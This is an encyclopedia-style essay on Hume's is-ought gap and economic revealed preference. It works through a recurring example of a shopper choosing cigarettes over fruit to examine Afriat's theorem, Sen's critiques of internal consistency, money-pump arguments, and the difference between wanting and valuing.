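# Is-ought gap and revealed preference: whether what an agent does entails what it ought to value

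## The question, and the steps between doing and ought

The is-ought gap is the apparent logical distance between statements of fact and statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually trace it to a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). "Hume's law" is the thesis that descriptive premises alone never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what is good or what someone ought to do or value. Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring how people rank things from what they choose. The two subjects meet whenever someone infers from what an agent does what is good for that agent or what it ought to care about. Economists do this when they judge from shoppers' purchases whether a tax leaves them worse off. Ordinary people do it when they say that a friend keeps going back, so it must be worth it to her.

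Every Friday for a year, Ana has stopped at the same shop with enough money for either a pack of cigarettes or a bag of fruit, and she has always bought the cigarettes. Does it follow that cigarettes are good for her? Does it follow that she ought to value smoking? Most people will answer no, at least to the second question. It is harder to say where the inference fails, because several of its steps look harmless.

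The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Existing theories of demand assumed that shoppers maximise their utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty, and Samuelson proposed to start from purchases. If Ana buys cigarettes when she could have afforded fruit, she reveals a preference for cigarettes over fruit. If she could not have afforded the fruit, her purchase would show nothing about how she ranks it. Given enough purchases, an economist can check them against a few axioms of consistency and, if they pass, construct a single ordering that fits them all. "Preference" in this technical sense is just that ordering, which is the same whether Ana enjoys smoking, does it from habit or hates it.

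The inference from Ana's Fridays to what she ought to value passes through six claims:

1. **Recorded choices.** Each Friday Ana bought cigarettes and could have bought fruit.
2. **A consistent ordering.** One ranking, with cigarettes above fruit, fits all the Fridays.
3. **What she wants.** Ana desires cigarettes more than fruit, and buys them for that reason.
4. **What she values.** Ana takes smoking to be good, or worth wanting.
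5. **What is good for her.** Ana's life goes better with the cigarettes than with the fruit.
6. **What she ought to value.** Ana ought to take smoking to be worth wanting.

Every step up to what Ana values infers one fact from another. These steps can fail. She may be buying for her father, so the ordering misleads about her own wants, or she may crave cigarettes and wish she didn't, so she wants what she does not value. But these are ordinary factual errors, which someone could correct by talking to Ana. The step from what she values to what is good for her goes from a fact to a norm. This change is easy to miss because the word "values" already sounds evaluative. A historian can report that a royal court thought duelling honourable without agreeing. Likewise, someone who says "Ana values smoking" reports Ana's verdict and leaves open whether she is right.

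The last step, from what is good for Ana to what she ought to value, goes from one normative claim to another, but it still needs its own premise, perhaps that people ought to value whatever makes their lives go better. That premise can be disputed. If Ana has a small daughter, she may have reason to care more about the child's lungs than about her own pleasure. Some people use "good for her" to mean something measurable, such as years of life. For them, what is good for Ana is a factual matter, and this last step is where the argument moves from fact to norm.

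### What Hume asked authors to supply

Hume ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, with a complaint about how other moralists write. They start in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, in sentences built on "is" and "is not". Then, "of a sudden", every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume calls the change imperceptible but of the greatest consequence. He wants authors to notice and explain the new word, and to show how this new relation can be deduced from others entirely different from it, which "seems altogether inconceivable". He is confident that this small precaution would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

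The same complaint could be made about a consultant's memo on tobacco tax. Suppose the consultant writes that Ana buys cigarettes, would go on buying them at a somewhat higher price, and prefers them to fruit, so the tax will make her worse off. The word "ought" never appears, but "worse off" is an evaluation, while every earlier claim is about what Ana does. Hume was writing about morals, not welfare. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, takes Hume's "ought" to cover only moral evaluations, but is open to a reading that includes evaluations of every sort. Most later philosophers have used the wider version, which Ana's case requires.

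Just before the famous is-ought paragraph, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. The reader finds the vice only by looking inward, in a feeling of disapproval. Hume therefore compares vice and virtue to sounds and colours, which the philosophers of his day located in the mind and not in the object. Similarly, a complete film of Ana's Fridays would show cravings and payments, but no further fact about what is good for her.

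A long footnote in the same section shows what Hume thought was missing. His target, William Wollaston, had traced all wrongdoing to falsehood, arguing that a thief who uses another man's goods in effect declares them to be his own. Hume replies that even if this is so, Wollaston must still explain why falsehood is wrong. Without that explanation, we face "the same difficulty as at the beginning". Botwinick, in *Hume on Is-Ought*, writes out the argument Wollaston needed: falsehoods should not be perpetrated; this action gives rise to a falsehood; therefore this action should not be done. The first premise is a bridge premise, one that links the facts to a normative claim.

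For Ana, the obvious bridge premise is "what people regularly choose is good for them". If we add it to the Friday receipts, the conclusion follows. But any argument becomes valid when someone adds a suitable premise, so we still need to know whether the bridge is true. We can't learn that from the receipts, because we need the bridge to interpret them. One way out would be a bridge that is true by definition. Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, discusses such "analytic bridge principles" and observes that if there were any, facts could entail moral conclusions after all, because of what the words mean. Pigden adds that nobody has yet demonstrated one of the right kind.

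### Impossible, or only unexplained?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, almost every reader assumed Hume thought that nobody could supply the missing reason. In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre argued that Hume thought the transition possible and was only asking for it to be done properly. According to Botwinick, earlier readers had taken "seems altogether inconceivable" as ironic and "deduction" to mean strict entailment, whereas MacIntyre took "seems" literally and "deduction" to mean any sort of inference. On this reading, Hume was looking for the right kind of fact, and MacIntyre proposed the fact that, by common consensus, a course of action furthers the public interest. No separate premise telling people to pursue the common interest is needed, on this view, because a consensus of interest is part of what "ought" means.

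Geoffrey Hunter, in *Hume on is and Ought* (1962), also denied that Hume separated "ought" from matters of fact. According to Botwinick, Hunter argued that a moral judgment in Hume's theory simply states how the speaker feels, and so is itself a statement of fact. Hunter recognized that this creates a problem, because if one person reports approval of an act and another reports disapproval, both reports can be true, and the two have nothing to disagree about.

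MacIntyre's best evidence was that Hume himself seems to pass casually from "is" to "ought". Qu's example is Hume's attack on the "monkish virtues" (celibacy, fasting, penance and the like) in his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume argues that these qualities are vices because they harm and displease their possessor and everyone else. Qu replies that Hume is relying on an unstated premise, that any qualities that harm and displease in this way are vices, and that Hume had said nearly as much a few lines earlier. With that premise included, one of the argument's premises is already moral, so its moral conclusion doesn't violate Hume's law.

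MacIntyre had considered this answer and dismissed such premises as compressed definitions. Qu points out that Hume presents the link between virtue and usefulness as a discovery made by observation, and admits to some diffidence about it, which would be odd if it were a definition. Pigden, however, argues in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue* that Hume needs it to be true by definition that a virtue is whatever wins a spectator's approval, because otherwise the enquiry into which traits win approval could not begin. The two positions may be compatible, since "virtues are the traits we approve of" could be a definition while "we approve of useful traits" is a finding. Qu allows for something like this.

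The tone of the passage supports the older reading better. Qu compares the passage to Hume's discussion of induction, where Hume also asks his opponents to produce their reasoning and plainly believes they have none. It would also be strange for Hume to speak of subverting a system whose only fault was an unstated step.

Interpreters also disagree about how much Hume meant to exclude. Pigden thinks Hume was making a point about logic. Eighteenth-century logicians held that a valid conclusion is already contained in its premises, so an "ought" that is absent from the premises cannot appear in the conclusion. This would hold even if there were no deep difference between facts and values, though modern attempts to prove the thesis have had to refine it. Qu thinks Hume excluded probable inference as well, because "deduction" in Hume's day commonly meant any argument, and because Hume concludes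 that reason, including probable reasoning, does not perceive vice and virtue. That evidence is persuasive, but the argument Qu then reconstructs for Hume is weaker. It stretches Hume's principle that the unobserved resembles the observed into a demand that conclusions resemble premises. It also relies on "is" and "ought" being "entirely different", which Hume asserts in the passage without defending it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that other interpreters think he left room for probable arguments to ethical conclusions.

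On both MacIntyre's and Qu's readings of Hume, the tobacco memo's argument is still incomplete, because it gives no reason for moving from what Ana prefers to what makes her worse off. The two readings differ over whether one more fact could be that reason.

### Why desire looks like the place to find value

Even if facts about the world do not supply an "ought", facts about what people want can look more promising than most, partly because of Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to discover what exists and what causes what, but these discoveries do not move us to act unless they concern something we already want or fear. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In the second *Enquiry*, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man exercises for his health, and wants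 health because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. If every chain of reasons ends in something wanted for its own sake, it is natural to look for the source of value in people's wants, and then in the choices that reveal them.

Hume did not go that far. He allows that a desire can rest on a mistake. He may long for a fruit because he imagines it is delicious, and the longing stops when someone corrects him. Similarly, if Ana buys her brand because she believes it is harmless, she wants something that the cigarettes don't provide. Hume also doesn't think that correcting such mistakes would make people prefer what is good for them. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater", and people "often act knowingly against their interest". Those remarks make sense only if what someone most wants can differ from what is best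 for that person. So on Hume's view, Ana makes no error of reason if she prefers cigarettes while knowing the harm, but her preference doesn't show that they are good for her.

### Entailing, evidencing, constituting

People who say that choices show what is valuable may have any of several claims in mind, and they often run them together.

One claim is that behaviour *entails* value, meaning there is no possible case in which Ana buys as she does and the cigarettes are not good for her. A single possible counterexample would refute this. Suppose Ana has tried to quit four times, hates the smell in her curtains and gives in to a craving each Friday. Her receipts are identical to a contented smoker's, so the entailment fails without a bridge premise linking what she buys to what is good for her.

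A more modest claim is that behaviour is *evidence* of value, so that Ana's purchases make it more likely that what she buys is good for her. How much more likely depends on a ratio:

P(she buys it | it is good for her) ÷ P(she buys it | it is not good for her)

If Ana would buy some food in nine weeks out of ten when it was good for her, and in three out of ten when it was not, then a purchase triples the odds that it is good for her. With cigarettes the two rates may be nearly equal, because addiction keeps her buying either way, and a year of Friday purchases would then be very weak evidence. Estimating the rates also requires some independent idea of what is good for people, since otherwise nobody could check how often their choices match it. So treating choices as evidence also requires a bridge premise, though a looser one, such as "people's choices tend to track their good". If Qu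 has read Hume correctly, Hume would have insisted on such a premise.

The remaining claim is that behaviour partly *constitutes* value, meaning that it helps to make a thing valuable. Suppose Ana joins a choir on a whim. After three years of Tuesday rehearsals, this choir matters in her life in a way that an equally good one across town does not, partly because she has kept going. If her attendance partly constitutes the choir's value, some of that value would be missing had she not attended, whereas if it were only evidence, the value would be the same without it. The claim that attendance can add value is itself a claim about value, so it is another bridge premise that needs its own defence. Even if it is true, what Ana does still doesn't entail what she ought to value. Years of smoking might give cigarettes some small value in her life, but lung disease could far outweigh it.

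Suppose Ana tells the writer of the tobacco memo that she wishes she could stop smoking. If her purchases entailed that cigarettes were good for her, the writer could ignore the remark. If they are only evidence, her remark is evidence too, and the writer has to weigh it against her purchases.

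## Checking whether choices fit one ordering

A year of receipts yields a preference ordering only if a single ordering fits all of them. The tests for this grew out of a complaint about circular explanation. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction, or "utility", that goods give people. By 1938 the newest theory had dropped this psychology, and Samuelson argued that explaining behaviour by utility had therefore become circular. Saying that Ana buys cigarettes because they give her more utility explains something if utility is a feeling, but it only restates that she buys them if her buying is the only sign of her utility.

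Many economists had turned instead to indifference curves, which join baskets that a shopper likes equally well. They assumed that these curves have a particular shape: roughly, the more fruit Ana already has, the fewer cigarettes she will give up for another bag. Samuelson questioned this assumption. People can't learn the shape of the curves by introspection any better than they can learn utility, and economists seemed to assume the shape mainly because it led to plausible predictions about demand. Samuelson therefore made assumptions about purchases directly.

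That article helped give Samuelson a reputation as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) calls this picture misleading because from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured ordinal utility, in which the numbers attached to options record only their order. The article's approach and ordinal utility later turned out to be much closer than they look.

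### Three axioms

The pair (packets of cigarettes, bags of fruit) describes a basket, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Suppose Ana buys basket x at prices p, and y is another basket.

- x R y means that p·x ≥ p·y, so y cost no more than what she bought. Economists read this as "x is revealed preferred to y".
- x P y means that p·x > p·y, so y cost strictly less. They read this as "x is strictly revealed preferred to y".

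Three axioms of consistency use these relations:

- **The weak axiom** (Samuelson, 1938). If x R y, and x and y are different baskets, then y R x is false.
- **The strong axiom** (Hendrik Houthakker, 1950). No chain of different baskets leads back to its start: never x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ R x₁.
- **The generalised axiom** (Sydney Afriat, 1967, under another name). No such chain closes with a strict step: never x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

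The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three. Suppose Ana has 5 euros each week and buys one thing. In the first week she buys cigarettes when she could have afforded fruit but not chocolate. In the second she buys fruit when she could have afforded chocolate but not cigarettes, and in the third she buys chocolate when she could have afforded cigarettes but not fruit. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank cigarettes above fruit, fruit above chocolate and chocolate above cigarettes. No ordering can contain such a cycle, and the strong axiom rules it out.

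Unlike the strong axiom, the generalised axiom allows ties. Suppose packets and bags each cost 1 euro, and Ana buys 8 packets and 2 bags one week, then 2 packets and 8 bags the next. She could have afforded either basket in both weeks, so her choices violate the weak and strong axioms. But both baskets cost 10 euros, so neither is strictly revealed preferred, and she may like them equally.

### Afriat's theorem, with an example

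Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could observe what a shopper would buy at every possible set of prices. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that Afriat took the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases. Afriat's theorem concerns whether an ordering or utility function can *rationalise* the list, which is different from justifying the purchases. An ordering rationalises the list if it ranks each basket the shopper bought at least as high as every other basket she could have bought for the same money.

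Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as the equivalence of four conditions. If any one of them holds, they all do:

1. Some ordering rationalises the purchases, and under it every basket has another basket, as close to it as you like, that the shopper prefers.
2. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
3. There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each trip t such that, for every pair of trips s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
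4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

The second half of condition 1 is a weak form of the assumption that the shopper wants more. In condition 3, Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the utility of the basket from trip t, and λₜ as the extra utility that another euro would have brought on that trip. The inequality then means that the utility of any other basket is at most the utility of basket t plus λₜ times the difference in cost at trip t's prices.

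A shopper who maximises utility must satisfy the axiom. If Ana buys x when y costs the same, y can't be better than x. If y costs less, she could have bought y and spent the change on something else she wanted, so x must be strictly better than y. If a chain of these comparisons ended with a strict step back to its first basket, that basket would be better than itself, which is impossible. The theorem's more surprising part is the converse, that a suitable utility function exists whenever the axiom holds.

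Here are two trips for Ana, with an altered version of the second:

| Trip | Prices | Ana buys | Cost of (8, 2) | Cost of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (8, 2) | 10 | 7 |
| Second | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | 18 | 10 |
| Second, altered | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | 14 | 15 |

On the first trip Ana spent 10 on (8, 2) when (3, 4) cost 7, so (8, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (3, 4). On the second trip (8, 2) would have cost 18 and she spent 10, so her purchase reveals nothing about how she compares the two. There is no conflict, and by the theorem suitable numbers must exist. One set is u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 0, with both multipliers equal to 1:

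- u₂ ≤ u₁ + (7 − 10), which is 0 ≤ 0.
- u₁ ≤ u₂ + (18 − 10), which is 3 ≤ 8.

The proof also provides a recipe for a utility function: for any basket x, take the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across the trips. For a basket of a packets and b bags, this gives

U(a, b) = min{a + b − 7, 2a + b − 10}.

Under this function, each bag adds 1 to utility. Each packet adds 2 up to the third packet, and 1 after that. Any basket that costs at most 10 on the first trip has a + b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 3, which is the utility of (8, 2). Any basket that costs at most 10 on the second trip has 2a + b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0, which is the utility of (3, 4). On each trip, Ana therefore chose a basket with the highest utility she could afford.

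If the second prices are instead (1, 3), Ana pays 15 for (3, 4) when (8, 2) costs 14. Each basket is then strictly revealed preferred to the other, so her choices violate the axiom. The inequalities would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Since both multipliers are positive, each basket would need a lower utility than the other.

Dziewulski and colleagues note that a shopper who maximises utility can violate the axiom when every good comes in whole units, because her leftover money may not be enough to buy anything. Cigarettes come in whole packets, but this doesn't explain Ana's violation as long as she always wants another packet. On the altered trip, the spare euro would have bought another packet, making (9, 2), and on the first trip, the spare 3 euros would have turned (3, 4) into (6, 4).

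The theorem assumes that the shopper prefers more to less. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same number rationalises any purchases, because every basket is then as good as any other. The theorem also assumes that the shopper had the same ordering on both trips.

It proves that a function exists, but Ana need never have consulted one. If she had chosen by rolling dice and happened to avoid a cycle, the function would still exist. Some tests are also too easy to pass. At prices (2, 1), nothing Ana could have bought for 10 would have conflicted with her first trip, because (8, 2) would have cost 18. Passing that test is therefore no evidence that she has stable preferences.

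### Many functions, and no intensities

The utilities 3 and 0 are one choice among many. With both multipliers at 1, the inequalities hold whenever the first utility exceeds the second by at least 3 and at most 8. If we take 8 and 0 instead, the recipe gives

V(a, b) = min{a + b − 2, 2a + b − 10},

under which a packet adds 2 up to the eighth packet. V rationalises the two original trips as well as U does. But the two functions disagree about baskets that Ana has never had to choose between. U gives (6, 0) a utility of −1 and (3, 4) a utility of 0, so under U she prefers the basket with fruit. V gives them 2 and 0, so under V she prefers the six packets. Her receipts leave this open, and only more purchases, at other prices, could narrow it down.

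Even if an economist knew Ana's whole ordering, the sizes of the gaps between her utilities would still be arbitrary. U gives (3, 4), (5, 3) and (8, 2) the utilities 0, 1 and 3, so moving from the second basket to the third seems to matter twice as much to her as moving from the first to the second. If we replace every utility with its cube root, the three numbers become 0, 1 and about 1.44, and moving from the second basket to the third now seems to matter less than half as much as moving from the first to the second. Cube roots keep every basket in the same order, so both functions predict exactly the same purchases, and Ana's shopping can't show which set of gaps is right.

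Demuynck and Hjertstrand make this clear by adding a condition to the theorem, which they call the Varian inequalities. It requires only one number per trip. If one basket is revealed preferred to another, its number must be at least as high, and if it is strictly revealed preferred, its number must be higher. This condition uses only the order of the numbers, and it is equivalent to all the others in the theorem.

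U also doesn't show that Ana's appetite for cigarettes tails off. Under U, the fourth packet adds less utility than the third because of how U was constructed. When prices are fixed per unit, any purchases that satisfy the axiom fit some concave utility function, so the data could never have counted against concavity.

If the tobacco memo reports that the tax would lower Ana's utility by 3 units and raise her daughter's by 2, its writer is treating utilities as amounts that can be compared and added across people, and no test of consistency supports treating them that way.

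### What counts as the same option

Somebody has to decide which options the axioms apply to. Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that this makes the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He imagines a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if the basket had held two. She therefore chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom. Yet her choices aren't odd once we know she was being polite. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

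In another of Sen's cases, an extra option gives the chooser information. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine would have changed his opinion of the host, even though he would never have considered taking it.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to reconcile such cases with the standard theory. For the apple, they add a list of prohibitions, each pairing a menu with an option that the chooser may not take from it. Her choice need only be the best of the permitted options. Since good manners forbid taking the last apple, choosing nothing no longer implies that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple. For the tea, they describe the outcomes more fully. Having tea at a house where people use cocaine is a different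 outcome from having tea at a house that is presumably free of it, so an ordering can place staying at home between the two.

Ana's failure at prices (1, 3) can also disappear if her choices are described differently. The generalised axiom compares baskets and ignores how much money she has left. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2024) studies a shopper who weighs the goods she gets against what she spends on them. Its test compares prices. If what Ana bought at one set of prices would have cost less at another, she is better off at the other. What she bought at (1, 3) cost 15 and would have cost 7 at (1, 1), so she is better off at (1, 1). What she bought at (1, 1) cost 10 and would have cost 14 at (1, 3), so nothing ranks (1, 3) above (1, 1), and she passes. Perhaps she favours cigarettes when the shopping leaves her plenty of money and fruit when it doesn't. An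 ordering can accommodate that only if it ranks baskets together with what she spends on them.

The philosopher John Broome developed this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences appear to form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if Maurice counts staying at home after turning down mountaineering as a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome.

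If that reply is always available, no behaviour is inconsistent. If we described each of Ana's options by its date, its price and everything else on the shelf, no option would come up twice, so no two purchases could conflict and some ordering would fit whatever she did. That ordering would be useless for predicting what she will buy next Friday. Unrestricted prohibitions have the same effect, since an observer could suppose after every choice that some norm had forbidden all the alternatives. Bossert and Suzumura place no limits on which norms their method can represent, though they say they do not recommend every such norm.

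Broome's solution was to count two options as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, but the date on the receipt normally would not. This gives the test some content, though it relies on a normative judgment about which preferences are reasonable.

An economist who wants only to predict Ana's purchases can probably avoid judging which differences between options should matter to her. Whether she responds to dates, prices or politeness is a factual matter, and the economist can describe her options using the differences she responds to. The judgment is harder to avoid when someone uses the test to criticise her. If Ana really does treat cigarettes differently on odd and even dates, her choices fit an ordering that distinguishes the dates. Anyone who still calls her inconsistent must believe that dates shouldn't matter to her.

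### Is inconsistency a mistake?

If everyone agrees on the descriptions and Ana's purchases still fail the test, then no single ordering of those options fits what she did, assuming she always wants more. That doesn't mean she did anything wrong. Her tastes may have changed between the trips, or she may have shopped one week and her partner the next. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, data on household spending often conflict with the assumption that a household behaves like a single shopper, which has led economists to model its members as separate people who bargain with each other. The household's combined purchases could be inconsistent even if each member's preferences are consistent.

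Afriat's theorem does not include the normative claim that choices ought to be consistent. If the memo's writer argues that Ana chose badly because her purchases violate the generalised axiom, the argument has the is-ought gap that Hume complained about. The gap is easy to miss because economists use "rational" both for behaviour that fits an ordering and as praise.

Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, takes from Sen the conclusion that internal consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to be maximising what she aims at. The polite guest shows that it is not necessary. It is not sufficient because Ana could confuse two brands and always buy the one she means to avoid, and her purchases would still be consistent. Osmani also reports Sen's own, broader idea of rationality as the discipline of subjecting one's choices, aims and values to reasoned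 scrutiny, which someone could fail to do while passing every test in this section.

The best-known argument that people's preferences ought to be consistent is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers cigarettes to fruit, fruit to chocolate and chocolate to cigarettes, and will pay a few cents to exchange any of these for one she prefers. She starts with cigarettes. For a few cents each time, a trader exchanges her cigarettes for chocolate, the chocolate for fruit, and the fruit for cigarettes. She ends up with the cigarettes she started with and less money, and the trader can begin again. The argument is that nobody should be open to losing money for nothing in this way, so nobody should have preferences that go round in a circle.

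Ana's altered trips contain a milder version of this loss. She paid 10 for (8, 2) and 15 for (3, 4), a total of 25. If she had bought each basket on the other trip, (8, 2) would have cost 14 and (3, 4) would have cost 7, a total of 21 for the same goods. At the original second-trip prices of (2, 1), the same swap would have raised her total from 20 to 25. So the generalised axiom does detect something a careful shopper might care about.

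One reply is that Ana can look ahead. If she sees that the three trades will bring her back to where she began, she can refuse the first one and lose nothing, even though her preferences still form a cycle. Defenders of the argument can answer that she avoids the loss only by turning down a trade she prefers, which suggests that her preferences are a poor guide to action. That seems right, but it is weaker than the original charge, because it shows only that cyclic preferences would be awkward for someone who met such a trader, and most people never do.

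The argument also applies less well to receipts than to preferences that someone holds all at once. If Ana's daughter came to stay in the second week, Ana may have wanted fruit that week but not before. Paying 4 euros more to have each basket when she wanted it would not be a mistake. Similarly, a trader could not pump the polite guest by treating the last apple and one of two apples as the same thing, because she regards them as different.

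Even where the pump works, the argument depends on the premise that people ought not to give up money for nothing. Hardly anyone will dispute that premise, but it is itself a claim about what people ought to do, and it does not come from Ana's purchases. The argument also does not establish what she ought to prefer. She could break the circle by ceasing to prefer cigarettes to fruit, or by ceasing to prefer chocolate to cigarettes, and either change would stop the trader.

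## Inferring what the agent wants and values

Suppose a single ordering, with cigarettes above fruit, fits everything Ana buys in a year. We might infer that she wants cigarettes more than fruit, and perhaps that she thinks smoking is worthwhile. Both are factual claims about her mind, and both can be false even when the ordering fits perfectly.

### Belief and desire

People's preferences affect their choices only through their beliefs, so an observer who doesn't know what someone believes can badly misjudge what they want. Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo killed himself because he believed Juliet was dead, when in fact he could have lived with her. Anyone who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her, when the opposite was true. Hausman had already concluded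 in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear.

An economist could reply that this misdescribes Romeo's options, because he thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and of those he preferred death. That seems right, but to describe the options this way, the economist needs to know what Romeo believed, and the choice alone doesn't reveal that. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn human preferences, gives the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him, and her call is consistent with both.

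If we already know what someone wants, we can often work out what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research that did this with professional tennis players. We can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how likely the server thought each serve was to succeed.

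Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using bets to infer a person's beliefs and wants together. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of a dollar if the next flip lands heads, or on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of a dollar if it lands tails. She bets on tails. If she cares only about her chance of getting the dollar, she must think the probability of tails is above 0.55. She apparently believes that tails is "due", a mistake called the gambler's fallacy.

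Once we know that she mistakenly expects a streak of coin flips to end, we can learn what she prefers from her other choices. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. She asks for blueberries on the outcome she thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. If we had assumed that she makes no mistakes and just enjoys betting on a change, we could not have inferred which berries she prefers.

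This works only if her desire for a dollar doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Köszegi and Rabin call that assumption "painfully reasonable", and it is, but her choices can't establish it. They point out that ordinary revealed preference needs similar assumptions. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happier with death than with cake if someone imposed it on her. Her choices can't rule this out, because they don't show how happy she would be without a choice. In a less absurd version, Ana buys cigarettes whenever the shop has them and is relieved when it has run out.

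### Acting on commitment

Someone who knows all the relevant facts may still not choose what she would most like. Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to make this point in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. The police hold two prisoners in separate rooms, and each can confess or stay silent. Each cell below shows how the first prisoner, then the second, ranks the outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

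| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First confesses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by confessing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent and 2 instead of 1 if the other confesses. But they get only 2 each if both confess, and 3 each if both stay silent. Suppose both stay silent because each thinks it wrong to inform on a partner. An observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer will conclude that neither would have liked to go free at the other's expense. In fact, both would have liked that best but refused to bring it about. Sen noticed that two people who act as if they had different preferences can do better, by their real preferences, than two people who act on their real ones.

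*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes two motives for helping another person. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you miserable and you act to stop it, you act from *sympathy*, and you feel better when the torture stops. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you act because you think it is wrong, you act from *commitment*. Sen defines commitment as choosing something you believe will leave you worse off than another available option.

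Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because manners required it. He would have made the same choice with either motive, so we infer his motive from his complaint.

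The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects this description of the prisoners, as Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. On his view, we fill in the payoff table by asking what a prisoner would do if he knew the other's move, and we write the larger number next to the move he would choose. The numbers therefore already reflect any sympathy or commitment. If both prisoners stay silent, we wrote the wrong numbers, and they were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

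Lehtinen agrees that the numbers should include every motive, but denies that choices in the game can supply them. The table ranks "both silent" above "both confess", but neither prisoner can choose between those two outcomes. Neither prisoner knows the other's move when he chooses, either, so Binmore's question is about a different situation. This objection is sound. But even if Binmore could get all the numbers from choices in other situations, they would only record what each prisoner would do, with all his motives combined. We still couldn't learn from them that he longs to go free, which is a fact about what he wants.

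Hausman takes a different approach to ruling out choices that go against preference. He defines a preference as a person's comparison of the options in light of everything that matters to them, including loyalty, so the silent prisoner does prefer silence. This definition is sensible as long as nobody then assumes that the preferred option is the one the chooser would most enjoy or gain from.

### Wanting without valuing

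Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares three drug addicts. The first hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he would rather act on the desire to refrain, but he acts on the other. The second is happy to be an addict, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third has both desires and doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". All three take the drug, so we couldn't tell them apart if we recorded only what they took.

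The version of Ana who has tried to quit four times is like the first addict. She wants cigarettes on Friday in the sense that a craving moves her to buy them, so we can correctly infer a desire from the ordering, but we can't infer what she values from that desire.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), thought Frankfurt had drawn the distinction in the wrong place. Ana's wish to be rid of her craving is itself only a desire, so we need a reason to think it represents what she values any better than the craving does. Saying that she also wants to have that wish raises the same question about this further desire. Watson proposed that valuing is a judgment about what is worth doing, and that this judgment can differ from what moves us. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no good in it at all, not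 even a minor one that other considerations outweigh.

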